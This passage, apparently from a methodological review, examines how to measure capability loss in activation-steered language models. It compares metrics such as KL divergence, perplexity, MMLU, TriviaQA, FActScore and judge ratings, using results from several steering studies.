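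Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that this affects comparisons between texts. On GSM8K, the models were nearly certain of most tokens, and a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence. A given KL divergence there meant fewer changed tokens than on ordinary prose. Felicio recommends total variation instead, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

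TV = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

The total variation between the earlier predictions (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) is ½ × (0 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Across 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05.

Felicio also compared pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. When the copies came from different models and texts, KL divergence ranked the pair in the wrong order 10.8% of the time, and total variation did so 1.3% of the time. For copies of the same model on the same text, KL divergence was wrong 0.2% of the time. KL divergence should therefore be adequate for comparing steering strengths within one experiment, while total variation is safer for comparing results from different studies.

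These results may not carry over fully to steering. Felicio's explanation for the ratio near one depends on the disturbance affecting the model's predictions roughly like random noise, whereas steering pushes them in a chosen direction. Researchers would therefore need to check the ratio on steered models before relying on it, which is easy because the same two passes over a text provide both numbers.

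Neither measure can replace an accuracy test. Felicio compared two pruning methods on Gemma 3 4B at the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same rate of changed tokens. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### What perplexity is good for

Perplexity on human text is quick and easy to measure because the model only has to process existing text, which is much faster than generating answers, and there are no answers to grade.

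Perplexity can reveal a disturbance before any answers change. If steering lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6, a model that always chooses the most likely token still gets the question right, but its loss on that token rises by 0.41.

Averaging over many tokens makes small changes in perplexity easier to detect. Suppose the change in loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over the 32,768 tokens used to test each of Raj's models, the standard error of the average is 0.5 / √32,768, or about 0.003, so a 1% rise in perplexity would be detectable. The true error is somewhat larger because neighbouring tokens are related. By contrast, if 16 of 64 answers change between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √16 / 64, or 6 percentage points.

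These advantages make perplexity, like a fluency score, suitable for a first scan of many layers and strengths. In the deception study, it would have ruled out the response-based directions at strength −1 without asking the model any questions. Settings that pass still need tests of particular abilities, because perplexity can rise by only a few percent even when the model has become much worse at arithmetic.

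## Testing factual knowledge

Researchers who test a steered model's knowledge usually start with an existing benchmark, because it has an answer key and other studies report scores on it. But the result depends on the answer format. A steered model might score as well as it did before steering on multiple-choice questions, but much worse when it has to write out the answer.

### What three common benchmarks measure

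MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, including abstract algebra, law and world religions. Guessing gives a score of about 25%. The right answer is always among the options, so the model only has to recognize it. Many questions also need calculation or reasoning, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost facts.

TriviaQA requires the model to produce a name, place or date without being given options, and the evaluator compares it with a list of accepted answers. Recall is usually harder than recognition, so TriviaQA may detect a loss that MMLU misses. For example, a model that can still pick Canberra from four cities as the capital of Australia may fail to name it unaided. TriviaQA can also mark a correct answer wrong, for example if steering towards a dialect makes the model use a spelling that isn't on the list.

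TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A low score can therefore mean that the model repeats common falsehoods, even if it can answer many other factual questions correctly.

TruthfulQA is a poor neutral check when the target behaviour is honesty, because some steering methods aim to raise its score. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) describes one such method, inference-time intervention, which pushes activations towards "truth" directions to improve accuracy on TruthfulQA. A higher score then means that the steering worked, but it isn't evidence that the model's other abilities are intact.

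Steering that makes a model more cautious can raise its TruthfulQA score while reducing the number of correct answers it gives, because the benchmark counts a written answer such as "I have no comment" as truthful. Suppose a model gives 60 true and 40 false answers to 100 questions, and steering then makes it decline to answer 50 of them, including 25 it had answered correctly. Its truthfulness score rises from 60% to 85%, although it now gives only 35 correct answers. The benchmark's separate informativeness score would reveal this, but a study that reports only truthfulness would show an improvement.

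### Letter probabilities and written answers

To get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can end the prompt with "Answer:" and take whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token. Alternatively, the evaluator can have the model write a response, often with its reasoning, and look for the chosen letter in it.

Scoring by letter probabilities can credit a model with an answer it is unlikely to write. If a heavily steered model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.005, and the other 0.955 goes to tokens that begin a joke, the evaluator still records A. This method helps test whether the model can tell the right option from the others, but it doesn't show what a user would see.

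The measured capability loss also depends on which tokens the intervention affects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between steering every token, including the prompt, and steering only the tokens the model generates. The letter probabilities come from the activation of the last prompt token. If steering begins with the first generated token, it doesn't change that activation, so the measured loss is exactly zero at any strength.

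Some implementations also steer the last prompt token, since the model predicts the first word of its response from that position. The letter probabilities can then change, but only through that one position. By the end of a 200-token written answer, the model has been steered at about 200 positions, and its input includes any earlier mistakes.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, may have run into this problem. They steered two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters towards and away from six personas, including evil, humorous and passionate, by adding a direction at every response token. MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where a judge model found the text incoherent. Izawa and colleagues take this as evidence that MMLU can't detect this loss of coherence.

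The models generated their MMLU answers by always choosing the most likely token. If they gave the answer letter first, steering had little chance to change it, which could explain much of the stability. If they wrote several sentences before choosing, the result is better evidence that steering left their knowledge intact. The change under the hallucination persona suggests that steering affected the answers to some extent.

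An ablation in the same study is easier to interpret because it was active while the model read each question, not only while it answered. Izawa and colleagues zeroed the attention heads that contributed most to the personas in Qwen2.5 7B, at both prompt and response tokens. The personas weakened sharply while the MMLU score stayed steady.

Using both scoring methods helps locate a loss. When every token is steered, if written accuracy falls but letter accuracy doesn't, this suggests that the model still recognizes the answer but has trouble reasoning towards it or stating it. If both fall, the model probably also has trouble recognizing the answer. Steering fewer tokens can still cause losses. One of Herbster and colleagues' methods steers only tokens that look dishonest, yet a 70-billion-parameter Llama model still lost some capability.

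### A loss that the coherence score also revealed

In the Auto Steer study, Sprejer and colleagues tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on three randomly chosen questions from each MMLU subject. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Each question was paired with every target behaviour, such as being humorous, diplomatic or educational, and asked under four conditions: no mention of the behaviour, a request for it in the prompt, Auto Steer, and both the request and Auto Steer. This produced 9,576 responses per model.

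In the paper's headline comparison, accuracy falls from 66% with a request in the prompt to 46% with Auto Steer on the smaller model, and from 87% to 73% on the larger one. Compared with the unsteered model without a request, accuracy falls by 17.8 percentage points on the smaller model and 12.1 on the larger one.

On the smaller model, coherence was 4.62 out of 5 with the request and 2.24 with Auto Steer, on a scale that starts at 1. On the larger model, the scores were 4.94 and 3.89. The rubric describes a 2 as "minimal coherence", so the text-quality score was enough to reveal a problem here. The study still shows how much damage steering can do at a vendor's default settings.

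The loss of accuracy varied widely between behaviours. On the smaller model, Auto Steer left accuracy at about 61% for concise, diplomatic and persuasive answers but reduced it to 33.3% for emotional, 32.2% for humorous and 24.7% for educational answers. The average loss of 17.8 points would be a poor guide to any of these. Humorous answers were less coherent than educational ones (1.4 against 1.7) but more often correct, so the behaviour with the lowest accuracy did not have the lowest coherence.

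The model may have retained some knowledge even though its accuracy of 24.7% is what guessing would give. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the tag that marks the final answer, and they report that missing tags strongly correlated with incoherent text. Suppose that, on 100 questions, the unsteered model gets 64 right and 34 wrong, and omits the tag on 2. The steered model gets 46 right and 24 wrong, and omits the tag on 30. Accuracy falls by 18 points, but among the tagged answers it is 65% before steering and 66% after.

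A missing answer is still a failure for the user, so the evaluator shouldn't discard it. The steered model may also have answered mainly the easier questions, in which case 66% is too high. Reporting right, wrong and missing answers separately would show how much of a loss could come from formatting.

Sprejer and colleagues tested only one steering strength. A weaker setting might have reduced accuracy while keeping coherence high, a loss that a coherence check would miss, but their data can't show whether such a setting exists.

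### A table described as "virtually unchanged"

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, used MMLU and TriviaQA to rule out general damage to the models as the reason steering changed how easily they could be tricked into harmful answers. They steered six models towards and away from three behaviours, which gives six steered scores per model on each benchmark. They describe performance as "virtually unchanged", with changes typically below 5%.

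| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered | TriviaQA, unsteered | TriviaQA, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama 7B | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 | 47.0 | 43.3 to 46.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 32.6 to 33.6 |

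Two of the models don't fit that description. Llama 7B's MMLU score fell by 3.6 to 8.5 points across the six settings, 6.0 on average, and its TriviaQA score also fell in all six. The six comparisons share one baseline, so they aren't independent, but the loss is large and consistent enough to report.

The largest change in the table is a gain of 12.3 points. Qwen 7B's MMLU score rose from 46.1% to 58.4% when Li and colleagues steered it away from a behaviour they call self-awareness. Steering seems unlikely to have taught the model any facts. Its unsteered score was oddly low, 20 points below that of the much smaller Qwen 3B. Qwen 7B may often have failed to answer in the expected form, and some steering directions may have happened to correct this. If so, its MMLU score measures formatting as well as knowledge, and better formatting could hide a real loss of knowledge.

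Some of the unchanged scores are also weak evidence. Gemma 7B scored 22.0% on MMLU in every condition, slightly below chance. If the test couldn't detect the model's knowledge before steering, it couldn't detect a loss either. The four Qwen models have the same TriviaQA score, to one decimal place, in all 24 steered settings, although their MMLU scores changed. Even harmless steering would normally change a few written answers. Perhaps the steering had no effect on the tokens that decided these answers, or wasn't active during the test. Comparing the steered and unsteered answers word for word would show which.

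The remaining results do support the claim of little damage. Qwen 3B hardly changed on MMLU, and Qwen 32B lost at most 1.6 points. Overall, steering lowered Llama 7B's score by several points, had small effects on three Qwen models, and gave results for Qwen 7B and Gemma 7B that are hard to interpret. A single sentence about all six models hides these differences. So does a maximum absolute change, because it omits the sign that distinguishes a gain of 12.3 points from a loss of 8.5.

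### The dispute over persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. The researchers trained models on data that brought out these traits and tried two ways of suppressing them. They steered some models against the trait during use, after training was finished. They steered others towards the trait during training, so that training would change the weights less in that direction, and then switched the steering off. They call this second method preventative steering.

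Anthropic reports that steering during use made the models less intelligent, whereas preventative steering caused "little-to-no degradation in model capabilities" on MMLU. One reader disputed the second claim, estimating from the results for the evil trait that a coefficient of 1.0 reduced the trait score from about 90% to 50% but also the MMLU score from about 58% to 50%.

A loss of 8 points would be substantial. But it's unclear from the objection whether the numbers come from steering during use or during training (preventative steering), which Anthropic's figure shows in separate panels. The numbers agree with Anthropic's own account if they come from steering during use, but contradict it if they come from preventative steering.

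One of the researchers gave further MMLU figures in reply to a separate question about whether preventative steering does harm when the training data is good. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a model on correct medical answers while steering it towards evil with a coefficient of 3.0. It scored 72.3% on MMLU, compared with 68.8% after the same training without steering and 72.4% for the original model. All these figures concern steering during training. The results on good data are reassuring, but they don't resolve the objection, which concerned a model trained to show the trait.

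After preventative training, a model runs without any intervention, so its MMLU score measures the effects of that training. Neither set of preventative results measures how much steering would degrade a finished model.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* compares the two approaches on newly learned facts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations, and tested it with a new rephrasing. Training raised accuracy from about 6% to 93%. They then used each kind of steering at the strength needed to return the rate of made-up answers to its original level. Accuracy on the new facts was 37% with steering during use and 79% with preventative steering. Steering during use also substantially lowered MMLU scores, while preventative steering fully preserved them.

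MMLU did not detect a 14-point difference in factual accuracy between the models trained with and without preventative steering. A broad benchmark contains few questions about any particular set of facts, so someone who needs a model to answer questions accurately about a company's products or a hospital's procedures has to test it on those directly.

Part of the 56-point fall under steering during use may not be lost knowledge, because steering against making things up could also make the model decline to answer more often. An evaluator could tell the two apart by counting declined answers separately from wrong ones, and by testing whether the model picks the right answer from a list of options.

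### Facts in free text

A benchmark question has one correct answer, but a summary or explanation contains many claims, and steering may make only some of them wrong. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models as they summarized conversations, news stories and scientific articles. As steering got stronger, the models first invented facts that suited the target behaviour, and later began repeating themselves. For example, steering towards positive sentiment sometimes led a model to report good news that wasn't in the source.

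To measure the inventions, Braun and colleagues had people check 25 news summaries per setting for contradictions of the source.

| Model | Steered property | Strength −1.5 | Unsteered | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 1B | Readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 8B | Sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 8B | Readability | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Sentiment steering more than doubled the number of contradictions in the smaller model. The counts for the larger model are too low to give a reliable rate. Braun and colleagues also compared the larger model's summaries with reference summaries, using measures of shared wording and similar meaning. Under sentiment steering, these scores were stable over the same range of strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. Measures of shared wording can miss a contradiction because a summary can change "criticized" to "praised" and still share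 nearly all its words with the reference.

One example contains an error that fits the target behaviour and another that doesn't. It uses a news story about the airline Finnair after the Malaysia Airlines crash in Ukraine. Without steering, Llama 1B wrote that people had criticized Finnair on social media. With positive steering, it wrote that Finnair "was praised" and had expressed sympathy to its partner Singapore Airlines, which is the wrong airline. A person checking only for exaggerated good news could overlook the second error.

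These errors differ from failures on TriviaQA because the model had the facts in its prompt. A steered model could recall facts well and still summarize a document inaccurately, so a researcher planning to use it for summaries should test both abilities.

When there is no source document, an evaluator can check claims against a reference work. FActScore, a common method, uses a language model to split a text into short factual claims and check each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth, 2026) uses FActScore on explanations tailored to 11 groups of readers, such as philosophers and game developers. It compares an existing steering method, based on average activations, with a new one that builds its direction from descriptions of each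 group's style and knowledge.

On 97 science questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.322 without steering when the prompt named the group. With the same prompt, it scored 0.126 under the existing steering method and 0.264 under the new one. Llama and Ministral models also scored lower with steering, and the existing method again lowered scores more.

The scores are hard to take literally. Only 32% of the unsteered claims were scored as true, yet nine specialists from three of the groups rated a sample of the unsteered explanations 4.56 out of 5 for plausibility. FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia material on a topic assigned to each question, and that material may not support every true claim. An explanation of DNA for game developers might correctly state that a game's code determines its behaviour, which an article about DNA is unlikely to mention. Fichtel and colleagues add that the language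 model checking the claims can also get facts wrong, so they interpret only the differences between methods.

Even the differences may partly reflect a change of subject, since tailoring an explanation means adding material about the reader's field. In one case, the existing method made the model answer "How does DNA work?" with program code for a class named DNA, which doesn't explain DNA but isn't a false statement about it.

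The specialists' ratings provide some independent evidence of a loss. Plausibility fell to 2.75 under the existing method and to 3.87 under the new one, although the new method also used a more detailed prompt in this test. But a game developer may find a wrong account of DNA plausible, so subject experts would be better judges of whether the claims are true.

The share of correct claims can also rise because a model makes fewer claims. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) therefore reports the total number of claims as well as the share that are correct. If an unsteered answer makes 20 claims, of which 16 are correct, and a steered one makes 5 that are all correct, the share rises from 80% to 100% but the number of correct claims falls by 11. Studies that steer towards caution or brevity need to report both numbers, because these behaviours are the most likely to shorten answers.

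## Testing reasoning and instruction following in written answers

Long written answers can reveal damage that is too small to notice in short ones. In a worked solution, each step relies on earlier ones, so a single wrong number can make the final answer wrong, whereas a summary with one false claim may still be useful.

### How small losses grow over many steps

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the unsteered model gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and the model never corrects one, it solves about 82% of such problems (0.99²⁰). If steering lowers its accuracy to 97% per step, it solves only about 54%, or about 55 fewer problems out of 200. On 200 one-step questions, the steered model would get only about 4 fewer right, a difference that chance could easily hide.

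*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to work out how long a task a model can complete. With accuracy p per step, the number of steps H at which the model still succeeds with probability s is

H = log s / log p

For a 50% chance of success, H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 23 steps at 97%. According to the paper, real models don't meet the assumptions, because their accuracy changes over a long task and they sometimes correct their mistakes.

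Self-correction can greatly improve accuracy on multi-step problems. If a model with 97% accuracy per step corrects half of its errors, its effective accuracy per step is 98.5%, so it solves 74% of 20-step problems. Steering that stopped it from checking its work would reduce the share solved to 54% without lowering the original 97% accuracy per step.

Errors also tend to cluster in hard problems. If the model gets every step right on half of the problems and 94% of steps right on the other half, its average step accuracy is still 97%, but it solves about 65% of all the problems instead of 54%. The formula explains why long problems are sensitive to damage, but it can't predict the size of the loss.

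### Choosing the problems

Test problems can be too hard to reveal a loss, as MMLU seemed to be for Gemma 7B, or so easy that a damaged model still solves them. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) is a clear example of the second difficulty. Vitenko steered Qwen3 models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, to spend less time checking their work. The study added one direction at the paragraph breaks in the reasoning and tested four model sizes on two sets of mathematics problems.

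| Model | 400 MATH problems, unsteered | Change with steering | 128 competition problems, unsteered | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 90.2% | −2.1 points | 50.0% | −7.0 points |
| 8B | 97.8% | −0.1 | 72.7% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 99.0% | −0.6 | 76.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 99.2% | −0.8 | 83.4% | −5.6 |

MATH is a benchmark of competition-style problems at five levels of difficulty. On the 400 MATH problems, the three larger models scored near 100% before steering and lost less than a point with it. On the harder problems, they lost between 3 and 6 points. Testing only on the easier set would have suggested that steering barely affected their accuracy.

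The smallest model shows the same pattern within MATH. On a standard set of 500 problems, its accuracy didn't change at level 1 and fell by 0.8, 1.0, 2.0 and 8.2 points at levels 2 to 5. Yang and colleagues test steering only on level 1 problems. Those may suit Gemma 2 2B, one of their two models, because a weak model has little accuracy to lose on harder problems, but testing a stronger model only at level 1 could miss most of the loss.

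It would be a mistake to discard every problem that the unsteered model has solved before, because a model may still sometimes fail a problem it has solved four times. On the full GSM8K test, Vitenko's smallest model lost 0.82 points. Almost all of that loss came from the 997 problems it had solved in all four earlier attempts, where it lost 1.03 points. On the other 322, it lost 0.16 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.25 to a gain of 1.86.

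Selecting problems the model solved before can also make steering appear to reduce accuracy more than it does. When Vitenko reran the unsteered model on the 997 problems, it scored 99.1% instead of 100%. Comparing the steered model with the old score would have nearly doubled the apparent drop in accuracy. It is safer to choose whole difficulty levels on which the unsteered model scores between about 40% and 85%, and then do new runs of both versions.

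The test should also use problems that the model solves more accurately when it writes out its reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction rose from 65.4% to 89.6% when it wrote out its reasoning. On a set of social questions, it scored 89.8% without written reasoning and 88.6% with it. The model may not need written reasoning to answer the social questions, so steering could ruin that reasoning without changing the accuracy.

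### Running the test and sorting the failures

The modified and unmodified models should get the same prompts and the same chance to write out their reasoning. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering greatly improved accuracy on GSM8K compared with prompting the model to answer directly. Much of that gain presumably came from getting the model to reason step by step. A test for lost capability would compare the steered model with an unsteered model that also reasons step by step.

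The length limit should leave room for late corrections. Vitenko had the smallest model reason about 387 problems and repeatedly asked for its answer along the way. Stopping once four requests in a row produced the same answer scored 13.7 points lower than letting the model continue. The model was still correcting answers that seemed settled, and a tight limit would have cut off some of those corrections.

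A tight limit also distorts the comparison when steering changes how long answers are. If the limit cuts off many unsteered answers but few of the shorter steered ones, steering will look less harmful than it is. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a limit that nearly all unsteered answers fit within, and by checking how many answers from each version reach it.

As on MMLU, researchers should count wrong answers separately from those the grading program can't read. When answers are long, they should also count those that never end.

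The grading program can also cause errors. Vitenko had to rewrite 8 of the 500 MATH reference answers because they used a shorthand for fractions and similar expressions. Eight answers are worth 1.6 points, about half of the 3.05-point drop that steering caused on that set. Such errors mostly cancel if both versions of the model write their answers the same way, but steering can change how a model writes. Reading a sample of the failures from each version is a simple way to check.

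Raj included eight worked examples in every GSM8K prompt and used a flexible rule to match the numbers. Both choices reduce the risk of formatting errors, so these errors are less likely to explain the average loss of about 10 points.

Yes-or-no tests need as many questions with the correct answer "yes" as with "no", because steering can push a model towards one of the answers. If most correct answers were "yes", a push towards "yes" could raise the score. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes a sports question that a model answered correctly until researchers steered it towards "yes". The steered model changed its answer and falsely claimed in its reasoning that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The example also shows that reasoning can support its conclusion and still rest on a false premise.

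### Answers that never end

Sometimes a steered model keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. Raj tested open-ended answers on four models, using 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, for a total of 288 sets. Each set contained one unsteered answer and two answers steered in opposite directions. The limit was initially 2,056 tokens, and Raj raised it to 4,096 to rerun any answer that reached it. After the rerun, 12 of the 288 sets still contained an answer that reached the limit.

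Twelve sets are only 4% of the total, but all came from Llama 3.1 8B. The model failed to finish 7 of 24 answers when steered against refusal, and 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. No unsteered answer had this problem after the rerun. Raj chose the steering strengths using multiple-choice benchmarks, which could not have revealed the problem.

Raj removed all 12 sets before a judge model scored the rest. This kept the comparisons matched, but the refusal scores for Llama 3.1 describe only the 17 prompts on which every version finished. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) finds that loops in reasoning models tend to start when the model gets stuck, before any visible repetition. If steered models behave similarly, the excluded prompts were probably among the harder ones, which would make the remaining scores too favourable. It would be safer to count unending answers as failures in the main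 result and report their number for each condition.

A model that reaches the limit may be in a loop, or it may still be reconsidering the problem in new words, in which case a higher limit might help. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts an answer as a loop only if it reaches the limit and keeps repeating the same content, so an answer that repeats an equation and then finishes normally doesn't count.

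Unsteered models loop too, so a study needs its own unsteered baseline. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B looped on 7% of prompts for prose and 16% of prompts for structured output, such as code-like data. Qwen3 4B looped on none of the prose prompts but on 21% of the structured ones. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping became less severe as models grew and their training improved, but it became severe again in models trained to reason at length. Low-randomness sampling also encourages repetition, according to the same paper. Raj always used the most likely token, so the same steering might cause fewer unending answers with ordinary sampling.

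A repetition penalty, a setting that makes the model less likely to repeat earlier text, can suppress loops but can also reduce reasoning accuracy. One common penalty, called DRY, lowered accuracy by up to 14.2 points in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* A researcher who applied it only to the steered model could mistake the penalty's effect for an effect of steering.

Average answer length can give an early warning. Herbster and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B towards compassion by adding a fixed vector. At high strengths, its average answer grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The token limit was 1,024, so most answers must have reached or nearly reached it.

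### What steering does to long reasoning

Vitenko's study also shows that a check of text quality can miss a loss in long reasoning. In a blind test, a judge model rated 200 pairs of correct MATH solutions from the steered and unsteered models. It found 85.0% of the unsteered solutions and 83.5% of the steered ones acceptable as worked examples for a student. The difference is well within the margin of error, yet steering had lowered accuracy on the hardest level by 8.2 points. The judge saw only correct solutions, so the result doesn't cover the text quality of incorrect ones.

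A likely reason for the loss is that steering removed useful checks along with useless ones. Many checks seem useless. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, the model already had the right answer before 42.6% of the paragraphs in which it expressed doubt, and it kept that answer in 97% of those cases. But some of the other checks repair mistakes, and harder problems probably need more of those repairs.

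Another result suggests that most of the steering loss may come from the model checking its work less, which was the purpose of the intervention, and not from general disruption. Instead of steering, Vitenko blocked the words that open a paragraph of doubt, such as "Wait", at the same places in the text. This doesn't edit the activations, but it lowered the smallest model's score on the competition problems by 6.5 points, close to the 7.0 points lost with steering. Vitenko cautions that the tests don't separate the two causes.

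For a user, the distinction affects the remedy more than the size of the loss. If steering disrupted the model's calculations, a lower strength might help, but if the model needs the missing checks, any method that removes them will cause errors. Halving the strength reduced the loss only from 7.0 to 5.6 points, which fits the second possibility, though the difference is small.

At full strength, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at the competition problems, another side effect that accuracy scores didn't show. The grading program could still mark the final answer, but a user who doesn't read Chinese couldn't follow the solution. The largest model reached the length limit in 39% of its answers when Vitenko raised its steering strength from 1.5 to 2.

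### Testing whether the model follows instructions

Steering can improve a model's reasoning while making it worse at following instructions, and a mathematics score would show only the improvement. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, the steering that raised GSM8K accuracy could also make the model reason when the prompt told it not to.

A steered model can write a fluent answer with the right length and topic but the wrong explanation. For example, if the request is "In exactly three sentences, explain why the Moon has phases", the model might write three sentences that blame the Earth's shadow, which causes lunar eclipses rather than phases.

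IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word count, a required keyword or a particular format. Under the strict scoring that Yang and colleagues use, an answer passes only if it meets every instruction in the prompt. If a model follows each of three instructions 90% of the time, it passes 73% of the time, and at 80% each, it passes 51% of the time. The result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but the program doesn't check content, so it would pass the answer about the Moon.

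A relevance judge rates whether the answer addresses the instruction. The judge that Yang and colleagues use considers only topic, not grammar, coherence or informativeness. The Moon answer should get the full 2 points, and so should a version with five sentences. This test can detect a model that drifts to another subject, but not one that stays on topic and does the task badly.

The judge's individual ratings are also imprecise. Yang and colleagues cite a check from the AxBench study in which five people each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's ratings correlated only moderately with the people's (0.58), about as well as the people's ratings correlated with each other (0.57).

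MT-Bench has 80 conversations covering writing, reasoning and several other kinds of task. Each includes a follow-up request, which tests whether the model can build on its previous answer, and a judge model rates the answers from 1 to 10. The judge may detect that the Moon explanation is wrong, but only if it has the relevant knowledge and good prose doesn't affect its rating. A loss in one kind of task may hardly change the average across all 80 conversations.

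Some failures may appear only after several follow-up requests. Herbster and colleagues held ten-turn conversations with a model steered towards compassion. With a fixed vector, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18%.

Researchers can also ask a judge to choose between the steered answer and the unsteered model's answer to the same prompt. Herbster and colleagues do this with AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. A win rate of 50% for the steered model means the judge has no overall preference, and a lower rate means steering made the answers worse. They adjust the win rate for length because judges tend to prefer longer answers.

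Comparing two answers directly can detect differences that a rating scale would miss, but it doesn't show whether both answers are poor. A 50% win rate can also hide improvements on some prompts and losses on others. The target behaviour may also influence the judge, who might, for instance, prefer a warmer answer despite a factual mistake. Asking the judge which answer better carries out the request, and varying the order of the answers, would help.

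Results from Herbster and colleagues suggest that none of these judge-based tests can replace a test with an answer key. The researchers compared three ways of steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty. One added a fixed vector to the activations at every token. The other two changed only activations that looked dishonest, either moving them to a set target or reflecting them across the boundary between honest and dishonest activations.

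| Method | Coherence out of 100 | Change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | 89 | about −13 points |
| Set target | 87 | about −16 |
| Reflection | 89 | about −3 |

Coherence was 95 for the unsteered model with an honest system prompt. The fixed vector and reflection had the same coherence score, but the fixed vector reduced MMLU accuracy about four times as much. The fixed-vector and set-target methods also did worse on MT-Bench and in the direct comparison, so those tests detected the damage too, but Herbster and colleagues found MMLU the most sensitive of the three benchmarks. Judges may have overlooked some wrong facts in well-written answers.

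The two columns describe different inputs, because the coherence scores came from conversations about the model's own failures rather than from exam questions. Ordinary text often fell on the "dishonest" side of the set-target method's boundary, so the method made large changes to tokens that needed no correction. Checking quality only on the target conversations would not have shown how the method affected answers to ordinary questions.

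### Fluent answers to the wrong question

Yang and colleagues rated fluency and relevance on the same 0-to-2 scale, so the losses are easy to compare. They steered models towards concepts that were usually unrelated to the instruction. The results below cover 50 concepts with 20 English instructions each, and every figure is a change from the unsteered model.

| Model | Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss in fluency | Loss in relevance |
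|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B | LAT | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | RePS | 1.39 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SSV | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Simple prompt | 1.45 | −0.03 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Tailored prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

LoReFT, which learns its edits from example responses, hardly affected fluency but lowered relevance by 0.42. That could mean that 42% of answers dropped from 2 to 1, or that 21% dropped from 2 to 0. RePS, which learns a direction from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, lowered fluency by 0.14 and relevance by 0.66. Fluency scores alone would have given little sign of either drop in relevance.

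LAT had the opposite result, losing more fluency than relevance. It takes its direction from the main pattern in the differences between contrasting activations, without further training. Clumsy or broken sentences can still be about the right topic, so a relevance score alone would have understated the harm from LAT.

A steered answer can lose relevance because the steering worked, not because the model was damaged. If someone asks for advice on a job interview and the steering inserts material about volcanoes, the answer will be less relevant. The methods were also trained on examples that encouraged this, since the instructions for writing those examples required a link to the concept even if the result was not fully coherent.

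The simple prompt in the table is good evidence for this interpretation. It was an instruction for the unsteered model to include the concept even if it was unrelated to the question or made no sense. Relevance fell by 0.51 while fluency rose slightly. The model hadn't lost any ability, because nobody had edited its activations and it was following the prompt.

But inserting a concept doesn't have to reduce relevance that much. The tailored prompts, which another language model wrote for each concept, raised concept expression by 1.08 and lowered relevance by only 0.04. A-PSR, the learned method from the earlier comparison of fluency and relevance, expressed the concept about as strongly as RePS but lost less than a third as much relevance. SSV, which learns a fixed vector from example responses, lowered relevance by 0.70 while raising concept expression by only 0.19, so its loss is even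 harder to explain as a result of successful insertion.

If the model was still supposed to answer the question after the intervention, a drop in relevance counts as a loss of capability, whatever the cause. Showing that steering damaged the model's ability to understand instructions takes more evidence, because steering may have pulled the answers off topic while leaving that ability intact.

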